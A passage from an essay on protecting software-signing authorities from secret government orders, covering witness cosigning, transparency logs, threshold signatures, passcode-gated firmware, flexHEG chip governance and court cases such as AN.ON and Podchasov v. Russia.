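A government that wanted to avoid a public fight like Apple's with the FBI could order a company to sign a special update for one suspect's phone and forbid it to tell anyone. The phone would install the update because the signature was valid. Everybody else would receive the ordinary release, so researchers would have no copy of the special one to examine. On an iPhone, the extra approval would hardly stand out even inside Apple, which already signs every installation separately.

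One defence is to build devices that refuse any code outsiders haven't already seen, so that a company can still obey an order to sign code, but not in secret.

### How witness cosigning works

The best-developed version comes from Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. For software updates it would work like this:

1. The maker stores its own public key in each device, along with the public keys of a group of independent witnesses.
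2. When it has a new update, it sends the file to the witnesses.
3. Each witness adds the file to a public record and makes whatever quick checks it can. It might check that the maker hasn't already released a different file under the same version number.
4. The witnesses sign, and the maker combines their signatures into one and attaches it to the update.
5. The device rejects the update unless enough witnesses, perhaps half, have signed.

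If a government compels the maker and *f* of the witnesses, and devices require *f* + 1 cosignatures, at least one witness outside the government's control must see every update.

A phone could easily check ten separate signatures, but a government might be able to command ten witnesses. The designers wanted thousands, so they used Schnorr signatures, which anyone can add together. Each witness has a secret key, *x*, and picks a new random number, *v*, for each update. It publishes only G^x and G^v, where G is a fixed public value and nobody knows a practical way to get from G^x back to *x*. Multiplying the published values adds up the hidden numbers:

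    combined key:         X = G^(x1 + x2 + ...)
    combined commitment:  V = G^(v1 + v2 + ...)
    challenge:            c = hash(V, update)
    each response:        r1 = v1 − c·x1,  r2 = v2 − c·x2, ...
    signature:            c, and r = r1 + r2 + ...

The device computes G^r · X^c. The secret keys cancel, which leaves V, and the device accepts if hashing V with the update gives *c*. For example, two witnesses with the keys 3 and 5 might pick the random numbers 10 and 20 and get the challenge 2. They respond with 10 − 2×3 = 4 and 20 − 2×5 = 10, which add up to 14. The check passes because 14 + 2×(3 + 5) and 10 + 20 both equal 30. Another witness would add a term to each sum without lengthening the signature.

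A dishonest witness could publish a public key that cancels out another witness's key, then sign on the other's behalf. To prevent this, the scheme requires every witness to prove that it knows the private key for its public key.

Syta and colleagues simulated up to 33,825 witnesses on 32 machines, with an artificial round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between witnesses. With 8,192 witnesses, signing took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Collecting a separate signature from each witness became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The combined signature was under 100 bytes when nearly everyone signed. If many witnesses are missing, it also needs up to one bit per witness to record who took part, so the worst case for 8,192 witnesses is about 1,100 bytes. Checking the combined signature takes about as long as checking an ordinary one.

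Witnesses can therefore sign quickly enough for software updates. But the experiments measured signing speed, and no witness had to examine any software.

### Ford's proposal for Apple

Bryan Ford, one of the designers, applied the idea to Apple in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (2016), a Freedom to Tinker blog post published twelve days before the scheduled San Bernardino hearing. He expected the FBI and other agencies to go back to secret demands once the publicity died down.

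He imagined a government secretly ordering Apple to sign a backdoored copy of iOS 11.2.1 for future phones that required cosigning. Apple would have to send the copy to the witnesses, who would notice two different files labelled 11.2.1. If Apple changed the label to something like "11.2.1.1", the witnesses would still notice a signed version that hardly anyone had received. Either discovery would attract security experts, who could compare the files.

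Ford argued that checking a public log afterwards wouldn't be enough. The FBI could force Apple to sign an update, force two American log operators to sign false receipts, and keep the phone offline so that it couldn't check those receipts with anyone else. Witnesses' cosignatures come attached to the update, so the phone can check them offline.

He admitted that witnesses might not recognise a back door, especially in a closed-source program. Apple, or a malicious employee, could also hide one in the release that everybody gets. He mentioned Juniper Networks, whose routers contained a weakened random number generator that an unknown attacker had taken over.

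Cosigning would not have kept GovtOS off Farook's phone. Judge Pym's order was public, so Apple could have shown the file to every witness, collected the signatures and unlocked the phone. Witnesses could refuse to sign, but that would give them a veto, which raises different problems.

The scheme also has to be in the device from the start. An iPhone's permanent Boot ROM checks only for Apple's signature. If Apple added the witness check to a later program such as iBoot, a court could order the company to sign a copy of iBoot without the check.

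### What devices and owners check in 2026

The systems in use mostly rely on transparency logs, public lists that an operator can add to but can't alter unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one short value, the checkpoint, represents the whole list. Changing any old entry changes the checkpoint. Proving that an entry is in a list of a million takes about 20 hashes. Witnesses sign each checkpoint after confirming that the new list still contains the old one, so the operator can't show a suspect one list and everyone else another.

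Apple uses a public log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server proves cryptographically which software it is running, and the phone encrypts its request only for servers whose software is in the log. This check would block a secretly installed version, because phones would send nothing to a server running unlisted software. In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple alone still approves the software.

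The check has two gaps. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update comes out, so a logged version could run for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. The check is also part of the phone's own software, which Apple signs, so a government that could compel an iOS update could have the check removed.

Google logs the firmware of its Pixel phones, from the Pixel 6 onwards, but the phone does not check the log when it starts. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains how an owner can check the firmware by connecting the phone to a computer, installing developer tools and running a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". A failure is evidence that something is wrong, but by then the phone has already been running the firmware. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* presents the log mainly as a deterrent, since an attacker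 who has stolen Google's key must either leave the bad image out of the log or expose it there.

Google added its Android apps to a similar log in May 2026, along with the parts of the operating system that it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* says that any "one-off" version "will be detectable". That is true if somebody checks the phone that received it. A suspect who has no reason to distrust the phone probably won't check it, and can't if the police have it.

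Smaller projects come closer to what Ford proposed. Sigsum, an open logging system for signatures, includes witnesses' cosignatures in its proof that an item is in the log, and users can require them (FOSDEM talk, *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency*, 2025). The programming library *boot-transparency* can check the files a computer starts from against such proofs, even offline. The Armored Witness, a small device built to cosign logs, checks both signatures and log evidence before it runs its own application (transparency.dev, *armored-witness-os*). No mass-market phone appears to require outside witnesses before it loads its firmware.

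### The German anonymity service that logged a user

In 2003 a German court ordered a change to the software behind AN.ON, a free service whose source code was public. Two universities and a regional data protection office ran the service, which hid its users' internet addresses by relaying their traffic through a chain of servers. The case began in June, when police investigating child pornography asked AN.ON to identify a user. It kept no records, so the police asked whether it could record future visits to a particular address.

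Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski (2003) say in the project's own account, *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"*, that staff agreed to do this if a judge ordered it, and that they wrote the code. A Frankfurt court issued an order in early July. The data protection office complained that the order relied on a law covering only data that a service already collects, but AN.ON had to obey while the complaint was pending.

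Weimer (2003) explained on the security mailing list Bugtraq how the code worked. The last server in the chain compared each request with a list of patterns. If one matched, the server logged the request with an identification number and sent the number back to the first server, which logged it beside the user's address. Combining the two logs identified the user. This was possible because Dresden's technical university ran both ends of the chain that most people used.

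The project told nobody, because German law generally forbids releasing information about a current investigation. But it kept publishing its source code, and a user found the new function in August. The project confirmed the logging on 19 August, less than eight weeks after adding the code.

The project's court victory didn't result from the exposure. A higher court had already suspended the order on 11 July, but because of a "technical mistake" the project didn't hear about it until 26 August. The project then switched off the logging, which had recorded a single visit. Four days later the police obtained a search warrant and took that record from the project. The higher court overturned the original order in September.

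The Register's *Net anonymity service un-backdoored* (2003) criticised the operators for staying silent until a user found out. It suggested they could have posted a warning, leaked the story to the foreign press or shut down the affected servers in protest. Bäumler and colleagues called the silence a mistake, though they still didn't know how to tell users about such an order without breaking the law.

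AN.ON is good evidence that published source code can expose a compelled change despite a gag. But the exposure depended on the operators' goodwill. Users had no way to check that the servers ran the published code, so an operator that wanted to keep the change secret could have run a different version. Weimer pointed out that the project could have avoided the trouble by not publishing the source, and he doubted that the publication was an accident.

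### Why a log entry needs source code behind it

Private Cloud Compute has the enforcement that AN.ON lacked, because phones check which version a server is running. However, Apple publishes only some of its security-critical source code.

A log entry contains a digest, which identifies a file without describing what it does. Researchers can study the finished program, but this is slow, and a few altered instructions are easy to miss among millions. Source code is much easier to read, but it helps only if readers can confirm that the logged file came from it. To do that, they would have to compile the source themselves and get exactly the same file. Usually the files differ, because compilers often add details such as the time and the name of the folder. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone who compiles the same source gets the same digest.

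Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could also rebuild each update before signing it. This might take hours, but the delay would be acceptable for software released every few weeks. A witness could give one signature to confirm it has seen the file and a second to confirm it has checked it.

Because Apple's builds aren't reproducible, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, had to reverse-engineer the software on iPhones and Macs to find out whether it followed the published protocol. It mostly did. They then took a token that entitles a device to use the service and replaced its signature with zeros, and Apple's servers still answered. The published source code checks that signature, but the live service seemed to skip the check. The flaw is minor because each request also needs a second valid token. Still, the published code was a poor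 guide to what the servers did, and the researchers discovered this only by experimenting on the live system.

### Orders that would get past the witnesses

If an order covers every user, the log would show nothing unusual, only one release with one version number. That release could still target one person through a hidden instruction that runs only on a phone with a certain identifier. It could also fetch its instructions from a server later. AN.ON's published code had this weakness. According to Weimer, readers of the source could see the logging function but not which patterns were in use, and the operators could have made it log every request by changing the pattern to ".*", which matches anything.

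Australia's legal ban on systemic weaknesses complements cosigning, because the ban is strongest against changes that affect everybody and witnesses are best at exposing a file made for one person.

A state could also ask for a flaw that looks like a bug. Witnesses would sign it within seconds, experts might overlook it for years, and if they found it, the company could call it a mistake. But publicity makes this riskier for the state, since anyone who finds the flaw can use it, including against the state's own officials.

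Witnesses might be ordered to keep quiet. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping them by region and requiring enough signatures from several regions. In one of their examples, the "Five Eyes" countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, Britain and Australia, form a single region, so gag orders in all of them would silence only one group. A state might instead steal witnesses' keys or demand them. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* warns that misuse of a witness's key is much harder to detect than misuse of a log's, because witnesses keep no history of what they have signed.

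No court appears to have decided whether a gagged company may send a compelled update to outside witnesses. Officials could argue that doing so reveals the order. The company could answer that its devices will reject the update unless it is sent to witnesses, and officials would then have to give up either the secrecy or the update.

Syta and colleagues also propose a fallback that police could exploit. In case too many witnesses disappear or try to blackmail the maker, a device could accept an update with few or no cosignatures if its owner starts the installation by hand while the device is unlocked. This wouldn't have helped the FBI with Farook's locked phone, but it would help police who hold an unlocked one or can trick a suspect into pressing "install".

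A log can expose a compelled signature only if someone reads it. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* says that witnesses confirm that everyone sees the same list but can't tell whether a firmware log contains legitimate firmware, so specialists in each product have to judge the entries. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* adds that people often check that a log is honest and forget to check that its contents are safe. Even AN.ON's users, who were technically minded and worried about surveillance, took weeks to notice the change.

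Proof-checking hardware would make part of this reading easier. If chips accepted only logged specifications, anyone who could read the formal language could compare a new specification with the old one line by line, with no compiler in between, and see a secret exception for a ministry. This advantage disappears if the specification points to a separate list or contains a classifier, unless the log also includes that list or classifier and somebody tests it.

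A log would do much less to expose compelled withholding. It records what a signer has approved, so an order to hold back a fix or reject a messaging program would produce no entry.

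## Can dividing the key, or giving it up, defeat compulsion?

Public logs make a compelled signature hard to hide, but they don't stop a state that is willing to act openly. To leave such a state with no one it can usefully compel, designers can split signing power among holders in different countries, so that no government controls enough of them. They can also build a device on which the maker's signature can't do what the state wants, or destroy the means of signing.

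### Signing as a group

Threshold signing divides signing power among *n* holders so that any *k* of them, but no fewer, can produce a valid signature. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method behind it in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The paper opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

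Shamir's solution makes the secret the height of a curve at position 0. For a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the signing key is 5 and the line rises by a randomly chosen 3 at each step. The first holder gets the height at position 1, which is 8, and the second gets the height at position 2, which is 11. Together they can draw the line and trace it back to 5 at position 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could have any height at 0. A threshold of *k* uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number.

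In Shamir's example, a company's executives carry shares of its cheque-signing key on cards. A machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key again. Whoever controls that machine could copy the key while it exists. Newer schemes sign "without ever reconstructing the keys", as ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a conference talk, puts it. Schnorr signatures, which the witness scheme in the previous section used, show how. Each signature needs a fresh random number, here 20, and the holders share it in the same way as the key. If the challenge is 2, they calculate:

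    holder 1:  24 − 2×8  = 8
    holder 2:  28 − 2×11 = 6
    line through 8 and 6, followed back to position 0:  10
    the whole key would have given:  20 − 2×5 = 10

The signature is correct, and nobody has seen the 5. Real schemes add steps to deal with holders who cheat.

A signature made with a split key looks like any other, so a maker could in principle split its existing key without changing devices already sold. NIST is still collecting reference material on these threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes what the agency wants, and a third round of preview talks is scheduled for September and October (NIST, 2026).

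Shamir also showed how to issue new shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve with the same height at 0. If the holders do this every few months, a government that obtains one share this year and another next year can't combine them to recover the key.

Splitting a key among one company's employees protects against theft but does little against a court order. The judge would address the order to the company, which could tell all the employees to sign. To resist compulsion, the key holders have to be independent of each other, and there have to be enough of them.

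### How many holders?

Suppose that a state or alliance can coerce *c* of the *n* holders. It can force an approval if it controls at least *k* of them, so preventing that requires:

    k ≥ c + 1

It can force a veto if the remaining *n* − *c* holders are too few to sign without the ones it controls. Preventing that requires:

    k ≤ n − c

Both conditions can hold only if *c* + 1 is no greater than *n* − *c*, which means:

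    n ≥ 2c + 1

Shamir reached the same proportions by considering lost and stolen shares. With *n* = 2*k* − 1 shares, the group can lose *k* − 1 of them and still recover the key, while a thief with *k* − 1 cannot.

Seven holders can therefore withstand an alliance that controls three of them, if the threshold is four:

| Threshold, out of seven | Holders needed to force an approval | Holders needed to block one |
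|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to eight, so raising the threshold makes it harder to force approvals and easier to force vetoes. At a threshold of four, an alliance of three can do neither. An alliance of four can do at least one at any threshold, because it can force approvals at four or below and block them at four or above.

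The rule assumes that a state can make a holder refuse as easily as it can make one sign. Refusals are usually easier to compel, because a state can use sanctions and licensing rules. If a state can make *a* holders sign and *b* holders refuse, the group needs at least *a* + *b* + 1 members. Against a state that could force two signatures or four refusals, seven holders would still be enough, but the threshold would have to be three signatures.

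Losing a share by accident also reduces the margin. If three of the seven holders withhold their signatures under pressure and a fourth has lost her share, the other three can't reach the threshold of four, and repairs stop. An eighth holder would allow for one lost share.

### Who counts as one holder

The protection a threshold gives depends on how many holders one government can reach, which may be many more than the number in its territory. Suppose the seven holders are two American companies, a British standards body, an Australian university, and institutions in Switzerland, Japan and Brazil. They come from six countries, but four of the holders are in countries that belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Whatever the threshold, four of seven holders are enough either to sign code or to block it. Replacing the Australian university with an Indian one would reduce the number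 in the alliance to three.

Suppliers could bring the number of shares Washington can reach back up to four. If the Swiss institution keeps its share in a security module from an American manufacturer, Washington might order the manufacturer to sign new firmware that uses or leaks the share. The Swiss institution would then be exposed to orders against its supplier, as iPhone owners are to orders against Apple. A shared employer or cloud provider would also link nominally separate holders. Weighted shares, which Shamir suggested for company presidents, would have a similar effect, because a government could get three shares by threatening one president.

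Where a key is kept can matter as much as the nationalities of the people who control it. At least three of seven volunteers from around the world normally have to take part when operators use the master key that secures the internet's domain name system. But the equipment holding the key is at two US sites, and a US court could try to bypass the volunteers by ordering the Californian non-profit that runs the sites to open the safes.

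Aarne and Petrie suggest how two blocs of countries that distrust each other could deal with shared suppliers. Each bloc would design and make its own version of the security processor, and a device would lock down if the two chips gave different answers. A back door in one chip would be useless unless the other bloc had built in the same one. The two blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted around the part that compares the answers, perhaps one bloc's casing inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie accept that this would cost more, perhaps raising the security overhead from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost.

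### How flexHEG would approve updates

The most detailed plan for dividing power over AI chips is in two of the three 2025 reports on flexHEG, a proposed processor that would check how a chip is used. Petrie and Aarne give code for the basic test, in which the processor hashes the update, ignores signatures from anyone not on its list, counts each signer once and accepts the update when it has *k* valid signatures. Because the signatures are separate, they show who approved each update. A threshold scheme would produce a single signature that doesn't show this.

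They add four features to the basic test:

- **Different majorities.** Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might take fewer signatures.
- **Changing the signers.** An update can alter the list of signers or the number of signatures needed.
- **Evidence of not signing.** Anyone can prove that a holder signed by showing the signature. Proving that a holder did *not* sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the holder's key.
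- **Permanent commitments.** The holders could rule out certain kinds of update for ever by building the limit into a part of the system that nobody can change.

The sizing rule has to hold for the smallest majority that can approve a change, because a state will aim for the easiest change that gives it what it wants. If a list of forbidden prompts counts as a setting, a censor needs only the smaller majority required to change settings. Changing the signers needs to require the largest majority, since a state that briefly controlled enough holders could replace the others and keep control permanently.

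Evidence that a holder had not signed something would help holders assure each other that none had secretly given in. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each holder's key in a processor that numbers everything it signs, which would expose two conflicting approvals. But a state that had ordered a holder to refuse could demand the same evidence to check that the holder had obeyed. Permanent commitments give the strongest protection but are the hardest to repair.

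The two authors also expect politics to work against the sizing rule. The rule aims for a group in which no bloc can block an update, but major states would probably insist on having that power. Their simplest design therefore requires every approver to sign each change of rules, as in the bottom row of the table, where a single holder can veto anything. They say that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a change, but it needs *n* − *k* + 1, since the other *k* holders could otherwise still sign.

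Vetoes would be especially dangerous because rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and chips without current rules would lock down. An approver that had found a way around the system on its own chips could disable everybody else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules. A state could then block new rules but could not stop the chips. Security repairs count as changes, so a state could still block them. Extensions could also be abused. If one signature were enough, one state could secretly keep old rules in force in its own data centres. If the approvers were three blocs and an extension took two, any two could threaten to let the rules expire unless the third met their demands.

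Only parts of this exist. Checking several signatures is routine, and many devices already verify signed firmware, but the flexHEG processor, the numbered signing devices and the permanent limits on future rules are proposals. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million research programme with projects on the enclosure, the processor, recording workloads and checking them automatically. None of the four projects is about choosing the key holders or protecting them from their governments.

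### Shamir's criticism of Apple

When a key is divided, a group of its holders can still sign anything together. At the RSA security conference on 1 March 2016, while Apple was fighting the order to sign GovtOS, Shamir argued that Apple should have made its signature useless for unlocking phones.

"Apple goofed," he said, according to Tom's Guide's *Encryption Pioneers Disagree About Apple-FBI Case* (2016). Apple had tried to be able to say that it couldn't help, but it had left a loophole. Tsai (2016), in *Federighi and Cryptographers on FBI vs. Apple*, wrote that the loophole was that phones accepted updates signed by Apple without wiping the user's data. Tsai thought Apple's complaint about conscripting its engineers missed the point, since the FBI could in theory demand the signing key and write the software itself.

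In *RSAC 2016 Keynote Speakers Talk Apple, Encryption and the FBI*, Kontzer (2016) reports that Shamir wanted Apple to comply, close the loophole and wait for a better test case. But Shamir also said Apple was right to fight, possibly all the way to the Supreme Court. The other cryptographers on the panel sided with Apple. Complying would have been legally risky, because it would have given prosecutors an example to cite in the next case. Shamir's advice to close the loophole was technically sound, and Google soon built a phone that closed the same loophole.

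### Firmware that needs the owner's passcode

In *Insider attack resistance* (June 2018), Google engineer Willden explained how the company had protected its Pixel 2 phone from its own staff. A separate security chip checks the owner's passcode and limits how fast anyone can guess it. The chip's firmware is signed, but Willden pointed out that somebody has to have access to the signing key, and that a criminal or a government could coerce that person. He considered this dangerous for the employees as well as for users' data.

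Google therefore made the chip reject new firmware unless someone enters the owner's passcode. Staff can force an update, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but doing so wipes the secrets that decrypt the owner's data. *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (Mayrhofer, 2019) describes how this works in the next model, the Pixel 3. New firmware goes into the inactive one of the chip's two slots, and the chip treats it as untrusted until somebody enters the correct passcode. Resetting the passcode also wipes the secrets.

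If Farook had owned such a phone, Apple's position in court would have been much simpler. Signed firmware that allowed unlimited passcode guesses would have stayed in the chip's inactive slot until someone entered the passcode the FBI was trying to find. Forcing the installation would have destroyed the data the FBI wanted.

The protection is much weaker for a phone in daily use. The owner types the passcode every day, so a malicious update sent to the phone would probably become trusted the next time she unlocked it. The rule also covers only the security chip, so spyware in the main operating system could still read her messages once the phone was unlocked. Willden claimed protection only for lost or stolen phones, and police with a seized phone are in the same position as a thief. Detecting an update aimed at a phone in use requires something like witness cosigning.

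The drawbacks for owners are small. Repairs to the chip have to wait for a passcode, and anyone who forgets the passcode loses the data. Still, in its rules for other Android makers, Google only "strongly recommended" the feature at the time, though it said the feature would probably become a requirement.

### Apple's changes to the iPhone

Farook's iPhone 5C had no Secure Enclave, the separate processor that now guards an iPhone's secrets. Software that Apple could replace enforced the limits on guessing. Apple describes several later changes that reduce what its signature can do:

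- From the A10 chip, which appeared in 2016, some of the keys protecting data depend on a hash of the Secure Enclave's software. Altered software produces a different key, which doesn't open the data.
- From the A13, separate hardware calculates that hash, so that a flaw in the Secure Enclave's permanent start-up code should not defeat the protection.
- Devices first released from autumn 2020 count wrong passcodes in a separate storage chip, whose start-up code is permanent.

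The third change is the most direct obstacle to another GovtOS. When someone enters a passcode, the Secure Enclave sends a value derived from it to the storage chip, which works as follows:

1. It adds one to its counter.
2. If the count is over the limit, it erases the secret needed to unlock the data.
3. Otherwise it checks the value. If the value is right, it releases the secret and sets the counter back to zero.

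The chip counts each guess before checking it, so cutting the power at the right moment shouldn't give an attacker an extra guess. Ten random guesses at a six-digit passcode have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and new software for the main processor doesn't raise the limit.

Apple also made the Secure Enclave limit access to user data in the special start-up modes used for repairs, which the San Bernardino order had suggested as a way to load GovtOS. According to Apple, permanent code sets this limit in firmware-update mode on A12 and later chips, while iBoot sets it in recovery mode. The limit in firmware-update mode is safer if Apple is compelled, because Apple can sign a new iBoot but can't replace the permanent code.

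Ordinary updates need an exception to the first change because they alter the software the keys depend on. Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* explains that the hardware can re-encrypt a key in advance for the software expected after the update. Users then don't have to switch off the protection for each update, but their protection from Apple depends partly on what the installed software requires before it prepares the key. Apple says the aim is to block access after critical changes made "without user authorization".

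### The cloud key vault

Apple went further with the vault that helps customers recover their saved passwords if they lose their devices. It consists of clusters of hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that guard the recovery records. Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* says that each module in a cluster separately checks that the customer has not used up ten attempts, and that a majority must agree before the cluster releases the record. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record.

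The firmware protects the vault from a court because it sets the limit and Apple can no longer change it. Majority voting offers no such protection, since Apple owns all the modules. Changing the firmware required administrative smartcards, which Apple destroyed. In 2016 CircleID's *Does Apple Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question* reported that Apple had put the cards through a blender. Any attempt to alter the firmware or reach the private key makes the cluster delete that key, and customers then get a message inviting them to enrol again.

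Some commentators argued that Apple could have kept the cards for the police. One, writing on CircleID, imagined one copy in the safe of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and another in that of FBI Director James Comey. Schneier answered in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault* that police access would need a different vault that also accepted a signed message telling it to decrypt. Apple would have to protect the key that signed those messages while using it repeatedly for agencies in more than 100 countries. Frequent use makes a key much easier to steal or misuse, whereas the existing vault has no key that Apple can use.

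Destroying the cards also creates problems. If researchers find a flaw in the firmware, Apple can't repair the vault and has to build another and move its customers to it. Customers who make ten mistakes lose their record, and all customers have to trust that nobody copied the cards before they were destroyed. A government could also order Apple to build the replacement with an extra key, and if the order was secret, customers might see only the invitation to enrol again.

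### Code that nobody can change

Permanent code in a chip is the extreme case of giving up the key, since no signature can alter it. This also means that Apple cannot fix a flaw in that code, as became clear in 2019, when a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones sold over several years. IAIK's *iOS Platform Security* (2024), a university lecture, explains that Apple can fix flaws in later stages of start-up with an update, whereas fixing checkm8 requires a new chip. Farook's model was among those affected, so today anyone holding a phone like his could run unlocking software on it without Apple's signature.

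Making the hardware's proof checker permanent would stop a state from ordering a dishonest replacement, and choosing a machine-checked one such as Keel would reduce the risk of an unfixable flaw. Specifications are harder to make permanent because people will want to change them as AI changes. A designer could therefore make only the checker and a short rule against leaking data permanent, and let a group of signers with divided control update the rest.

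Passcodes are harder to apply to AI chips than to phones. A phone's owner is the person who needs protection, but the chips that run a chatbot belong to a cloud company, which the safety rules may be meant to restrain. If every new specification needed the owner's consent, the company could refuse a censor's list, but it could also refuse a limit on dangerous training. Licences that expire would force the company to consent, but a government would then again have reason to coerce whoever issued them.

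The chip could instead require the customer's approval. Apple's method of tying keys to software could be adapted so that the key to a customer's stored conversations depends on a hash of the current specification. If a ministry had the specification changed so that the ministry could read those conversations, the key would stop working until the customer approved the change. This would protect old conversations, but not new ones typed by a customer who clicked "accept" without reading, and it would not prevent a government from forcing key holders to withhold code.

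### Orders aimed at the next product

A maker that can't open its existing products can still receive an order about future ones, such as a British technical capability notice. Apple responded to its notice by withdrawing a feature from Britain, which a maker could not easily do with a chip's basic security. Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses gives makers a better defence against an order to redesign every device.

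A company that destroys its signing cards before any order arrives can truthfully say that it has nothing to hand over, but one that destroys them afterwards risks punishment for defying the court. Devices already sold keep their protection, so a government that controlled the next design would have to wait for people to replace them. That may take many years for phones, but less time for chips used in frontier AI. An investigation by the research institute Epoch AI, which Petrie and Aarne cite, suggests that an old generation of chips stops being useful at the frontier within about four years of a new one's launch.

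## Which laws and institutions can shield a certifying authority?

A maker that has split its key or destroyed its smartcards can still receive an order about its next product, and only law or politics can stop that order. A certifying authority might rely on legal limits on what states may demand, pressure from a friendly government, the immunity that treaties give to international organisations, or procedures that make orders harder to issue and to keep secret. Most tests of these protections come from disputes over data or payments, because courts have decided few cases about signing.

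### Legal limits on weakening everyone's security

Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses is the most explicit limit in the laws discussed so far, but no published judgment appears to have tested it. Statutory limits can also shrink. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption* reports that in 2005 the FCC extended CALEA, the 1994 US wiretap law, to broadband and internet telephone services. It also reports that Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, thought Congress might become more willing to limit encryption after a terrorist attack.

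Human rights treaties are harder to change than national laws because no single parliament can rewrite them. In July 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, gave the messaging company Telegram a week to supply whatever it needed to decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying that the six used "secret chats", which only the users' devices can decrypt, so it could not comply without weakening encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user in Siberia, and 34 others challenged the order. The Russian courts held that it didn't affect their rights, so Podchasov went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

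In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the judges found that Russian law violated the right to private life for three reasons:

1. It made services store the contents of every user's messages for six months and records about them for a year, whether or not anyone suspected the user of anything.
2. It gave the security services direct remote access to this data, without requiring them to show the company a court's authorisation.
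3. It made services decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, which risked forcing them to weaken encryption for all users. The judges held that this was disproportionate.

The third finding should help an authority that is ordered to weaken the specification on every chip. It would be less useful against an order like the one for GovtOS, the software that Apple was told to write for one phone. The judges relied on a claim Russia had not rebutted, that Telegram could not confine the weakness to the suspects. They also noted other ways to investigate, some suggested by a campaign group, such as exploiting flaws in a suspect's software or sending an implant to the suspect's device. A signed file that installs spyware on one phone is such an implant.

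The second finding is an argument against key handover. The judges called showing the authorisation to the company "an important safeguard against abuse", but a state that holds the signing key does not have to show anyone a warrant.

Podchasov also won as an ordinary user, without proving that anyone had read his messages. Customers can therefore still challenge the law when a gagged company may be unable to complain in public.

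### Who has to follow Podchasov

The judgment became final in May 2024. It binds only Russia and covers only events before 16 September 2022, when Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights. By then Russia had passed laws against carrying out any Strasbourg judgment that took effect after 15 March 2022. Podchasov had asked for €10,000 and received nothing, because the majority thought finding a violation was enough. A Council of Europe paper proposes that member governments keep examining important judgments against Russia, but they have little power over a country that has left. In August 2025 Russia restricted calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, and the next month it began requiring phone sellers to preinstall Max, a state-backed messenger.

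The ruling may have more effect in the 46 countries that remain in the Council of Europe, because the court normally follows its earlier reasoning. IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter, calls it "highly relevant" to all of them. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) interprets it as a message to other European governments considering back doors. British courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account, and Apple is relying on the Convention in its challenge to the Home Office.

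Britain's safeguards, such as serving a warrant on the company, address the second finding well but not the third, because a notice that stops Apple offering Advanced Data Protection in Britain affects everyone there who wants it. The Home Office could still argue that stored files differ from the private messages at issue in *Podchasov*, or that Apple can confine the change to one country.

### Help from a friendly government

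The US government protected Apple more effectively than anyone else in 2025. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) quotes a British official who told the *Financial Times* that July that the US vice-president was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office would "basically" have to back down. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the UK dropped its demand under that pressure, then issued a new one covering only British users. By October 2025, British government figures were saying that the Americans had stopped pressing the UK to withdraw the order. American pressure seems to have protected Americans without improving the position of people in Britain.

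British secrecy rules also limited who in Washington could help Apple. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the tribunal in a letter (Senator Wyden's office, 2026) that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. The government seeking the data could therefore decide which American officials learned enough about the order to defend the company.

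An authority based in the United States would have a more powerful government to protect it than one based in a small country, but it could not expect the US government to protect it from that government's own orders.

### What the US-UK data agreement forbids

Some of Apple's defenders thought Britain had broken a treaty-like agreement on access to data. Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains that US law would ordinarily prohibit Apple from giving Britain the data it wanted. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets the US make agreements that lift this prohibition, so that foreign governments can send orders directly to American companies. The US and Britain signed theirs in 2019, and it took effect in 2022.

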